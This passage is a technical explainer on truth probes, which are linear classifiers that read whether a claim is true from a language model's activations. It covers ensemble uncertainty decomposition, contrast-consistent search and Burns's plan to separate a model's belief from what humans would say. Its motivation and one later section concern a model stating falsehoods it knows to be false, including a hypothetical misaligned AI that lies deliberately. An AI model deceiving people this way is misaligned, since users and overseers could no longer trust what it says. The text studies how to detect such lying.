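# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in ensembles of truth probes

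## How an ensemble of truth probes is scored and its uncertainty divided

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a probability that a claim is true. A language model can write something false even when its activations contain the information that it is false, so researchers use probes to extract that information without relying on the model's answer. They often train several probes and average the outputs, since the average is usually less noisy than a single probe's output.

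Averaging also loses information. An average of 0.5 for a claim can mean that every probe returned about 0.5, or that half returned 0.95 and the other half 0.05. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) illustrates the same ambiguity with a model that looks at an X-ray and gives a 50% probability that the bone will need a cast. The scan itself may be ambiguous, or the model may not distinguish between two diagnoses, one that clearly requires a cast and one that clearly does not. A calibration check, which tests whether half of the scans rated at 50% turn out to need casts, can give the same result in both cases.

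The standard terms for the two kinds of uncertainty are epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much a model learns, because the same input can have different labels. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a fair coin. However many flips a model has seen, its best prediction for the next one is still a probability of one half for heads and one half for tails.

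Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains given the input, and a truth probe's input is a vector of activations. Whether Canberra is the capital of Australia is not random, but two claims with opposite truth values can produce nearly the same vector at some layer of the model, and then no probe at that layer can separate them. The resulting uncertainty counts as aleatoric if only that layer can be used, but as epistemic if other layers can be tried. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) makes the more general point that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can be classed as either kind depending on the model class and the features.

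### From activations to a probability

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a vector of numbers, the activation or hidden state. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a mid-sized open model, this vector has 3,584 coordinates. The researcher fixes one layer and one token, usually the last, and takes the vector h found there. A linear probe turns it into a probability:

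p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight per coordinate, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds the results. The sum z = w·h + b is the logit, or log-odds, and the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of 2.94 gives 0.95. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction the claim's activation lies.

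Training chooses w and b from labelled examples, usually by regularised logistic regression. This minimises the average of −log p over the true examples and −log(1 − p) over the false ones, plus a penalty on the size of w. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) use this method in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* to judge whether a model's own answers are correct, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) applies the same formula to claims of the form "a is larger than b". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) first subtracts the mean activation and then leaves out b, so the probe is defined by a direction alone. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier of this kind that, after some preprocessing of the activations, reached 94% accuracy on a test set of unambiguous truths and lies, using layer 12 of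 Llama-3-8B.

Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 an output falls. Dividing up the uncertainty requires more, namely that 0.8 should mean something different from 0.95. The training loss gives some ground for expecting this. It is a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one, and Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training on such a rule for exactly this reason. (Contrast-consistent search, which trains probes without labels, has a different loss, so this argument does not carry over to it.)

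### The average, and what goes into it

Call each probe in an ensemble a member, and let M members return p₁, …, p_M for one claim. The averaged output is their plain mean:

p̄ = (1/M) Σ pₘ

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combine their networks in this way, as a mixture with equal weights. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, built a large ensemble of truth probes and averaged the logits instead. They drew bootstrap resamples of the training data (N examples drawn with replacement from the original N) and fitted logistic probes to every attention head of every layer on each resample. In each layer they kept the head that did best on the training data, then averaged its logit over the resamples and then over the layers. The resulting score ranked true and false examples better than the methods it was compared with in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Fitting a separate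 weight for each layer, instead of weighting the layers equally, changed the ranking measure by at most 0.72 points out of 100.

That is a good argument for simple averages when the goal is ranking. But a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so Guo and colleagues did not need to ask what produced an intermediate score. The choice between averaging logits and averaging probabilities does matter when dividing uncertainty, because the algebra below holds for the mean of the probabilities but not for the mean of the logits.

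### Refits and candidates

The word "ensemble" can mean two rather different things. In a refit ensemble, all members are trained to predict the same target but differ because of incidental training details, such as the random starting point, the order of the examples or the sample of labelled claims. The best-known case is deep ensembles, which consist of several neural networks trained separately for one task. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained each network on the full dataset from its own random start and found that this produced enough variety. Bootstrap resampling made their results worse, and they link this to a resample containing only about 63% of the distinct examples.

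The opposite advice applies to linear probes. Regularised logistic regression is a convex problem with a single best solution, so runs with different seeds reach the same w and b if they all converge. An ensemble of five such runs would agree on every claim, but that agreement would not be evidence of low epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that resampling is a good source of variety for convex learners, and Guo and colleagues used it.

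In a candidate ensemble, each probe is fitted to a different candidate truth feature, meaning a feature of the activations that behaves like truth on the available checks but may track something else, such as what a human would say. A researcher who cannot tell which of several features is truth may fit a probe to each and average them. A candidate ensemble can also arise unintentionally. Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on each of seven question-answering datasets, and most pairs of weight vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), which suggests that the probes were not just noisy copies of each other.

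Refits agree more closely as the training set grows, because each resample determines w more precisely, but candidates may not. Extra labels on claims where the candidates agree make each probe more precise but don't help choose between them. A trusted label, meaning a truth value from a source accepted as reliable, can help if it is on a claim where the candidates disagree, but such labels are scarce. The formulas for uncertainty depend only on the numbers p₁, …, p_M, so they give the same result for refits and candidates that produce the same numbers.

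### The identity

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is. For a label that is "true" with probability p, the binary entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The logarithm is base 2, so H is measured in bits. H is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. H(0.8) is about 0.72 and H(0.95) is about 0.29.

Three quantities follow. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged output, H(p̄). The expected-entropy term is the mean of the members' own entropies, (1/M) Σ H(pₘ). The disagreement term is the remainder:

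disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

The disagreement term is defined as total uncertainty minus the expected-entropy term, so the two terms necessarily add up to the total. This remainder also measures how much the probes disagree.

Suppose we pick a member uniformly at random and then draw a label that is "true" with the probability pₘ that the member gave. The label is "true" with overall probability p̄, so its entropy is H(p̄). Once we know which member was picked, the entropy is H(pₘ), which averages over members to the expected-entropy term. The difference between H(p̄) and that average is how much knowing the member reduces uncertainty about the label on average, which is by definition the mutual information between the label and the choice of member.

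The same quantity is also an average distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a probability p lies from a reference q:

KL(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Take q = p̄, average over the members and split the logarithms:

(1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = −(1/M) Σ H(pₘ) − [(1/M) Σ pₘ] log₂ p̄ − [(1/M) Σ (1 − pₘ)] log₂(1 − p̄)

The first bracket is p̄ and the second is 1 − p̄, so the last two terms add up to H(p̄), and the right-hand side is the disagreement term. This term is never negative, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when every member returns the same probability. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) gives this form for finite ensembles and uses its information-theoretic name, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement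 as the sum of the KL divergences instead of their mean, so with their default of five members the value is five times as large.

The proof requires the mean of the probabilities inside the brackets. If two members give probabilities of 0.999 and 0.5, their mean is about 0.75, and subtracting the members' mean entropy of 0.51 bits from the entropy of that mean gives a disagreement of 0.31 bits. Averaging the logits instead gives a probability of 0.97, whose entropy is only 0.20 bits, so the same subtraction gives −0.31 bits. Dividing the uncertainty of an ensemble like that of Guo and colleagues therefore requires the members' separate probabilities.

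### Three ensembles that average 0.5

| Members' outputs | Averaged output | Total uncertainty (bits) | Expected-entropy term | Disagreement term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half at 0.8, half at 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half at 0.95, half at 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The divergences give the same figures. A member at 0.8 has a divergence from 0.5 of 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 = 0.28 bits, and a member at 0.2 has the same divergence.

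In the 0.8/0.2 ensemble, nearly three quarters of the uncertainty is in the expected-entropy term, even though the members split into two groups that favour opposite answers. This is because a probability of 0.8 still leaves a lot of uncertainty within each probe. For two equal groups placed symmetrically around 0.5, the disagreement term exceeds half of the total only when their probabilities are more extreme than about 0.89 and 0.11.

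The exact shares also depend on whether uncertainty is measured by entropy or by variance. The variance version splits the variance of the label, p̄(1 − p̄), into the variance of the members' outputs and the mean of pₘ(1 − pₘ). For the 0.8/0.2 ensemble that is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, so disagreement accounts for 36% of the total, compared with 28% under entropy. For the 0.95/0.05 ensemble the shares are 81% and 71%. Smith and Gal show that the variance of the members' outputs is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, so the two measures are close when the members' outputs are close. The three ensembles fall in the same order under both measures, but a rule that treats a claim as disputed when disagreement exceeds a third of the total would apply to the 0.8/0.2 ensemble only under variance.

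Because mutual information is symmetric, the disagreement term is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about which member to believe once a trusted label for the claim arrives. Suppose the label is "true". In the 0.95/0.05 ensemble, the two groups of members start with equal weight, and Bayes' rule changes their weights to 0.95 and 0.05. Uncertainty about which group to believe falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, and this reduction of 0.71 bits equals the disagreement term. A label of "false" swaps the two weights and gives the same reduction. In the 0.8/0.2 ensemble, the reduction is 0.28 bits. When all members are at 0.5, the reduction is zero because they all gave the label the same probability.

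Neither term in the identity can be negative, so the disagreement term (the mutual information) cannot exceed total uncertainty (the entropy of the average prediction). Smith and Gal point out that when this entropy is low, the mutual information must be low too. If every probe returns 0.99 for a false claim, both terms are close to zero.

### Equal weights are a prior

The identity also holds for other weights π₁, …, π_M that add up to 1, with every mean replaced by a weighted mean. The weights act as a prior, representing how plausible each member is before any further label comes in. Equal weights of 1/M are the prior that treats all members as equally plausible.

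Weighting the probes differently can have a large effect, even though the probes themselves don't change. If the group of probes at 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9 and the group at 0.05 gets a weight of 0.1, the averaged output moves to 0.86 and total uncertainty drops to 0.58 bits. The expected-entropy term stays at 0.29, since both groups have the same entropy, and the disagreement term falls from 0.71 to 0.30.

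Such weights can arise without anyone choosing them. If nine of an ensemble's ten probes are fitted to resamples of one dataset and the tenth is fitted to a different dataset, a plain mean gives the datasets weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This is harmless when the probes are refits of one target, because they are interchangeable. In a candidate ensemble, the number of probes per candidate acts as an implicit prior probability that the candidate is truth, and that number usually reflects which data was easiest to get.

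### Where the method comes from

The formula comes from active learning, the problem of choosing which examples are worth labeling. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to find the example whose label would give the most information about a model's parameters. Computing this mutual information directly requires the entropy of a distribution over very many parameters, which is rarely feasible. They pointed out that it also equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and both are simple to compute for a yes-or-no label. The best example is one on which the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual settings of the parameters give confident predictions. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

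The tests show the benefit of the subtraction on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes. A rival method that uses only total uncertainty did badly there because it cannot discount noise. Another method, which has a committee of models vote and picks the example with the most even vote, also did badly. It ignores how confident each model is, so a model's 0.51/0.49 prediction counts as much as a 0.95/0.05 one.

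Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles to get good uncertainty estimates without Bayesian inference. In their tests on unfamiliar inputs, such as letters shown to a network trained on digits, they measured the entropy of the averaged output, which is total uncertainty. They used disagreement only qualitatively, to find examples on which the networks differed.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) explicitly calls the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", and also gives the version with variances. Depeweg and colleagues worked with Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights. In one experiment, the noise varied with the input, and the data was dense in some regions and sparse in others. The disagreement term was high where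 data was sparse, but total uncertainty did not identify those regions. Choosing new training examples by disagreement gave better predictions than choosing by total uncertainty on two of three problems, and about the same on the third. Smith and Gal then applied the decomposition to image classifiers, to detect images altered to cause confident mistakes. They argue that an image halfway between a 1 and a 7 also has high total uncertainty, so a detector that relies on the total would raise a false alarm.

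### The conventional reading and its assumption

The convention is to treat the expected-entropy term as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement term as epistemic uncertainty. The justification comes from the Bayesian idea of a posterior, a probability distribution over possible models that weights each one by its prior plausibility and by how well it fits the data. If the ensemble members are draws from a sensible posterior, their disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model is right, and more data would reduce it. The entropy within each member is the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew which model was right.

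The disagreement term is epistemic uncertainty only if the ensemble's members are as varied as the hypotheses the evidence still permits. The expected-entropy term is aleatoric uncertainty only if the members' own probabilities are close to the true frequencies. Ahdritz and colleagues explain that the Bayesian reading usually assumes that the class of models contains the truth and that the inference is at least approximately correct. Under these assumptions, the posterior converges on the truth as data accumulates, but they add that both are often hard or impossible to check in practice.

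The quality of the inference appears to affect how the uncertainty is divided. Depeweg and colleagues compared several approximations to the posterior of the same network. Their preferred setting divided the uncertainty much as a slower reference method did, while other settings of the same algorithm divided it differently. Deep ensembles are even further from exact Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian, and they distinguish Bayesian averaging, which tries to find the single best model in a class, from an ensemble, which combines models. Wimmer and colleagues, who also object to mutual information as a measure, point out that the five to ten networks in a typical deep ensemble are a coarse sample of any distribution. Linear probes largely avoid this last problem because they take little compute to train, so a few hundred refits are feasible. However,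 more refits do not help if they sample the wrong distribution.

A recent case outside truth probing shows how much the disagreement term can depend on how the ensemble is built. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) attached five small trainable add-ons, called low-rank adapters, to one frozen language model. They treated the adapters as draws from a posterior and used the disagreement term to steer the model towards solutions it had not yet explored. In pilot runs, the adapters trained on the same data with the same objective. Within two to three training passes they became near-copies of each other and disagreement fell below 0.001, even though the model had not learned everything about the open mathematical problems it was working on. With a penalty that forces the adapters apart, disagreement stayed three to four orders of magnitude higher.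 That may well be useful for exploration, but a good deal of the measured disagreement then comes from the penalty.

The assumption is at least a reasonable starting point for refits of a truth probe on bootstrap resamples, provided the question is how well the labelled data determines one target. For candidate truth features, it also requires that truth be among the candidates and that the weights reflect how likely each candidate is to be truth. If a researcher happened to collect only features that track what people believe, the ensemble's members would agree closely about a popular misconception, and the disagreement term would be near zero.

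## Probes trained without labels: forced confidence and reversed signs

Trusted labels are scarce, and ordinary human labels contain mistakes, so a probe trained on them may learn what people believe rather than what is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. A CCS probe returns a number between 0 and 1 like any other linear probe, so a researcher can average several of them and split the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric terms as before. But CCS probes are trained with a different loss, which changes what both terms measure.

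### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from yes-or-no questions. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". Exactly one text in this contrast pair is true. The language model processes both, and the researcher records an activation vector for each, usually at the last token.

The two vectors differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Normalisation removes this difference by subtracting the mean of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and the mean of all the "No" vectors from each "No" vector. The remaining difference within each pair should then mostly reflect which answer is true.

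A linear probe turns the two normalised vectors into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand part is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that returned 0.5 for every text would also make this loss zero, so Burns and colleagues added the right-hand part, the confidence loss, which is zero only when at least one of the two texts gets a probability of 0. The sum is lowest when one text gets 1 and the other gets 0, regardless of which one is true.

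Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", and the probe's output is their average:

p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a consistency loss of 0.01, a confidence loss of 0.04 and an output of 0.85.

Training this probe is a non-convex problem, unlike regularised logistic regression, so the result depends on the random starting point. In 2022, Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times and kept only the run with the lowest loss. Their probes averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the language models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer.

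Averaging all ten runs would give a refit ensemble in the style of deep ensembles, but the runs can differ widely. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets, using one layer of Llama-2-7b. On statements about which country a city is in, accuracy was 99% with almost no spread. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points when the probe read the answer token. They attribute the spread to pairs that differ in more than one respect. In a dataset about plausible causes and effects, for instance, the direction that best separated the pairs tracked whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. Restarts of CCS can therefore disagree because they have found different features, but they can also disagree for a reason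 unrelated to the claims, which the section on signs below explains.

### Why every probe comes out confident

The confidence loss on a pair is 0.25 if the probe outputs 0.5 for both texts, but only 0.0025 if it outputs 0.95 and 0.05, whether or not the 0.95 goes to the right answer.

Logistic regression does not reward unjustified confidence, because its loss is a proper scoring rule. If half the claims in a group with nearly identical activations are true, returning 0.95 for all of them gives an average loss of 2.2 bits per claim, compared with 1 bit for returning 0.5. CCS is trained without labels, so its loss is no higher for a confident mistake than for a confident correct answer.

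The probe can also become more confident without learning anything. Doubling w and b doubles every logit, which turns an output of 0.8 into 0.94 and cuts the entropy from 0.72 to 0.32 bits. Every claim stays on the same side of 0.5, so accuracy doesn't change, but the confidence loss on a consistent pair falls from 0.04 to about 0.0035. How large the logits grow depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and the penalty on large weights. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities as future work.

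The loss pushes the members towards outputs near 0 or 1 whether a claim is clear, ambiguous or one that the language model has no information about. If all members return either 0.95 or 0.05 for a claim, the expected-entropy term is 0.29 bits, which would usually be read as little remaining aleatoric uncertainty. Here, the overall level of the term mostly reflects the training objective. The order of the outputs may still be informative, because a probe applies the same w to every claim and gives a less extreme probability to a claim close to its boundary than to one far from it.

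Forced confidence also distorts the disagreement term. Suppose that a claim is ambiguous given the activations, and that half the restarts label it true and half label it false. Well-calibrated members would all return 0.5, so disagreement would be zero and expected entropy would be 1 bit. Confident CCS members return 0.95 and 0.05 instead, and 0.71 of that bit counts as disagreement. A researcher who follows the convention of treating disagreement as epistemic uncertainty would conclude that more data or a better probe could settle the claim.

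Dropping the confidence loss is not a solution. When Schouten and Bloem did so, accuracy on the city statements fell from 99% to 70%, whereas dropping the consistency loss left it at 98%. They tried two other ways to exclude the all-0.5 solution, fixing the length of w and removing directions in which the training data does not vary, but neither restored the accuracy. They think the confidence loss steers w towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in contrast pairs truth is often one of those. Along a direction with hardly any variation, every output is close to 0.5, so the consistency loss is low even if the direction has nothing to do with truth.

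A confident CCS probe can return 0.5 if it rates both texts of a pair as true, or both as untrue. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) found that CCS probes often did this on claims they had not trained on. If p⁺ and p⁻ are both 0.95, the output is ½(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.5. Such a member adds a full bit to the expected-entropy term, even though the probe is confident about each text. Treating p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ as two separate members would assign 0.71 bits of that to disagreement and 0.29 to entropy. Both numbers are therefore worth storing, because averaging them hides disagreement within a CCS probe, just as averaging across probes hides disagreement between them.

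### Why some probes come out reversed

Reversing the signs of w and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. The consistency loss stays the same because it squares p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, which only changes sign. The confidence loss becomes min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which equals the original whenever p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1. Otherwise the two can differ a little, since the 2022 formula slightly favours low probabilities. The best constant guess under that formula is 0.4 rather than 0.5, with a total loss of 0.20. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, corrected this by taking the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so that a probe and its reversed copy always have the same loss.

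The loss is therefore the same for a probe that gets every claim right and one that gets every claim wrong. (Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss.) Training from −w mirrors training from w, so if the random starting points are as likely to be w as −w, each restart has an even chance of ending in either orientation.

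Four restarts can find the same feature, with one of them reversed. On a true claim, three probes then return 0.95 and the fourth returns 0.05. The average output is 0.725, total uncertainty is 0.85 bits and the expected entropy is 0.29 bits, which leaves a disagreement of 0.56 bits. All of this disagreement is spurious, because the four probes contain the same information. If the fourth probe's sign were flipped, the average would be 0.95 and the disagreement would be zero.

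On a false claim the average is 0.275, and the disagreement is again 0.56 bits. The ensemble still classifies both claims correctly, so an accuracy check would not reveal the problem. Disagreement that is about the same on every claim, easy or hard, is a better warning sign, because probes for different features usually agree on some claims and not on others.

With two probes in each orientation, the average is 0.5 on every claim, so it can't distinguish true claims from false ones, even though each probe can. Four restarts with random signs split evenly with probability 3/8. Adding restarts makes an exact tie less likely but brings the average closer to 0.5. On a true claim, the average of M probes typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.45/√M, which is 0.045 for a hundred probes.

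Burns and colleagues did not face this problem, because they kept one run and needed only one sign. They chose the sign that gave higher accuracy on the test labels, a step that Farquhar and colleagues call truth-disambiguation. This uses one bit of label information and ensures that even a useless probe scores at least 50%. Roger found that untrained random probes, with their signs chosen this way, averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

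Burns and colleagues also describe how to find the orientation without labels. If a probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side where this joint statement falls is the "false" side. This requires the language model to represent the truth of joint statements, and the probe to read it correctly.

### Aligning the signs by majority

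Every member of an ensemble needs a sign. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in ensembles of 128 or 256 probes. Instead of CCS probes, these ensembles use either random directions or the leading principal components of the differences within contrast pairs, which are the directions along which these differences vary most. Neither type of direction has a natural sign.

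Each member scores a claim by projecting the difference between the pair's two activations onto the member's direction. Members are added one at a time. Each new probe labels the training claims, and if its labels match the current ensemble's on more than 50% of them, it gets a weight of +1. Otherwise it gets −1, which reverses it. The ensemble's score is the weighted sum. This rule prevents the members from cancelling out, but the ensemble as a whole can still have the wrong sign, and Canavan and colleagues use test labels to set it.

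Splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts requires weights that work as probabilities, so they can't be negative. For members that return probabilities, the equivalent of a negative weight is to replace p with 1 − p for each reversed member and then average with equal weights. Projection scores would first have to be converted into probabilities. They also differ in size, so probes along directions with more variation have more influence on the sum. When Canavan and colleagues rescaled all members to equal variance on maths problems whose prompts also quoted a professor's answer, the ensemble did worse.

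Their alternative weighting uses labels from an easier task, comparing the size of two numbers. For each probe they computed the AUROC, the chance that a random true example scores higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They subtracted 0.5, divided by 0.1, exponentiated, and scaled the results to sum to 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5, and about 3,000 times the weight of one at 0.1. But a probe at 0.1 separates the examples as well as one at 0.9, only in reverse. The majority rule could reverse such a probe's scores and use it, while this weighting nearly discards it. Its advantage is that the weights are positive and sum to 1, so they can serve directly as the prior π in the division of uncertainty.

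Canavan and colleagues found that both kinds of ensemble helped only partially when the data contained features more prominent than truth.

### When the majority rule reverses a real rival

The majority rule treats a probe that mostly contradicts the ensemble as a reversed copy. But it could instead track a different candidate truth feature that gives the opposite answer on more than half of the training claims.

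Suppose ten probes for candidate A enter the ensemble first, then ten for candidate B, and A and B contradict each other on 60% of the training claims. Every probe returns 0.95 or 0.05. Each probe for B agrees with the ensemble on only 40% of the claims, so the rule reverses its sign.

| Training claims | Average before reversal | Disagreement before (bits) | Average after reversal | Disagreement after (bits) |
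| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% on which A and B contradict each other | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0 |
| 40% on which A and B agree | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

After the reversal, the ensemble looks certain on exactly the claims where a trusted label would help to choose between A and B, and divided on the claims where A and B agree. Mean disagreement falls from 0.43 to 0.29 bits, so a researcher who monitored only that figure would think the repair had worked.

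If A and B instead contradicted each other on 40% of the claims, the rule would not reverse B. The outcome therefore depends on which claims are used for training. A researcher who deliberately collects claims on which the candidates differ, because those are informative, makes a wrongful reversal more likely.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked the language model Chinchilla-70B to name the topic of a text, after examples in which a character called Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. Half of the texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random initialization, predicted Alice's wrong answers. The probes did well on the other texts. A probe for the correct topic and a probe for Alice's answers would therefore agree on about half of the texts, and if the proportion of company texts were slightly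 higher, the majority rule would reverse one of them. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by setting each probe's sign using only the texts that were not about companies, where Alice's answers were correct.

The order of the probes can also affect their signs. Suppose probe B agrees with A on 60% of the claims and with C on a different but overlapping 60%, while A and C agree on only 20%. If B comes first, whichever of A and C comes next gets +1. The last one then matches the sign of the other two's sum on about 40% of the claims, assuming each of those two determines the sign of the sum equally often where they conflict, so it gets −1. Signs this fragile may be common for principal components, because their scores are uncorrelated on the training data by construction, and a new component will therefore often match the ensemble on close to 50% of the claims.

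The rule doesn't use all the information in the rate of agreement. If the probes are accurate, a reversed copy should match the ensemble on almost no claims, so a 3% match suggests a reversed probe, while a 40% match suggests one that tracks a different feature. These cases are hard to distinguish when the probes are weak. Two probes that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 58% of claims, and reversing one lowers this to 42%, about the rate expected from a probe that tracks a different feature.

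Comparing the weight vectors of CCS restarts is another way to check for reversed signs. Roger trained CCS from ten random starts on datasets where it was accurate and found roughly the same direction each time, counting a cosine similarity of 0.4 as already large in a space of 1,024 or 4,096 dimensions. A clearly negative cosine between two restarts would suggest that one is a reversed copy of the other, but a cosine near zero would not settle whether they track different things.

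It is more reliable to set the signs with a few trusted labels on easy claims, where all plausible candidates give the same answer, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the non-company texts. Probes for truth and probes for what people believe both get a positive sign on these claims, and only reversed copies get a negative one. If a probe is right on 90% of such claims and its errors are independent, a majority over five labels gives it the wrong sign less than 1% of the time, and the same five labels can be used for every member of the ensemble. A probe for an unrelated feature, such as whether a text is pleasant, would score about 50% on number comparisons, so its sign would remain arbitrary.

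## What the model believes against what a human would say

A probe for truth and a probe for what people believe give the same results on easy claims, so those claims can't be used to tell them apart. They differ where people are ignorant or mistaken, which is also where a truth probe would be most useful. An ensemble that contains both kinds needs some other way to choose between them.

### Burns's short list

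In 2022 Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, proposed a way to make this choice without labels. He considered a future language model that trains on human text but has learned things no human knows. Such a model would presumably represent what a human would say about a claim, because that helps it predict text. Burns expected it to also represent whether the claim is true. He loosely called the second feature the model's belief. It was enough for his purposes that people could safely act as though the probe's outputs were true.

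Burns's argument starts from the hypothesis that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. For almost any question, it is useful to compute whether an answer is true and whether a human would think so, but computing whether Bill Gates would think so is useful only if the prompt mentions him. If there are only a few such features, a researcher can list them by repeating a search like CCS, each time looking for a feature that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with those already found. Burns also supposed that the model's belief would be on the list, so the researcher would only have to pick it out. He usually imagined that this would take 1 to 3 bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, but he thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

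Burns hoped to choose between the remaining candidate features without labels too. Suppose there are two, one for what a human would say and one for what the model believes. Humans know less than the model, so there should be hard questions that only the model can answer. On those questions, the human feature should give a probability near 50%, meaning "I don't know", while the model's feature should give a confident "true" or "false". The researcher can then pick the confident feature.

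This doesn't work for a candidate such as "what a misaligned AI would say", which would also be confident. For this case, Burns suggested using the disagreements between the candidate and the model's belief. Where the simulated AI contradicts that belief, it is lying, and to lie deliberately it probably has to keep track of its lies. The activations behind the simulated AI's answers should then predict the disagreements better than the activations behind the model's belief do.

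Burns presented all this as a rough sketch. He said explicitly that his experiments with CCS did not show how to separate a model's belief from what a human would say, and he guessed that the language models of the time represented only what a human would say.

### Ignorance and misconception

Suppose an ensemble has one probe for each of Burns's two features, and the model's belief is correct. All three claims in the table are true.

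| What people think of the claim | Human probe | Belief probe | Averaged output | Expected-entropy term (bits) | Disagreement term (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They know it is true | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 |
| They have no idea | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| They are confident it is false | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Where people have no idea, the human probe pulls the average down to 0.725, which still favours the right answer. Where people are confidently wrong, the average is 0.5, the same as for a claim about which neither probe has any information. The average is therefore least informative for firm misconceptions, which people are also least likely to check. The disagreement term can be used to find them, since it is more than three times as large for the misconception as for the claim that people know nothing about.

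The two terms are less useful for Burns's 50/50 test. On questions where people have no idea of the answer, the expected-entropy term of 0.64 bits is the mean of 1 bit for the human probe and 0.29 bits for the belief probe. It would be the same if the two probes swapped outputs, so it doesn't show which probe is unsure. To run the test, a researcher has to keep each probe's entropy separate and compare the probes over many hard questions.

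The test also assumes that people who don't know an answer would admit it. On a misconception, both probes have an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the test can't separate them. People also give confident answers to questions that nobody can answer, so a feature that predicts what they would say may be far from 0.5 on those questions too. The test is more plausible for questions where people would readily say they don't know, such as the result of a long calculation that nobody has done.

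The CCS loss rewards confidence, so it pushes the human probe away from 0.5 on the hard questions if they are in the training data. It would be safer to train on ordinary questions and keep the hard ones for the test.

### Ten copies of one opinion

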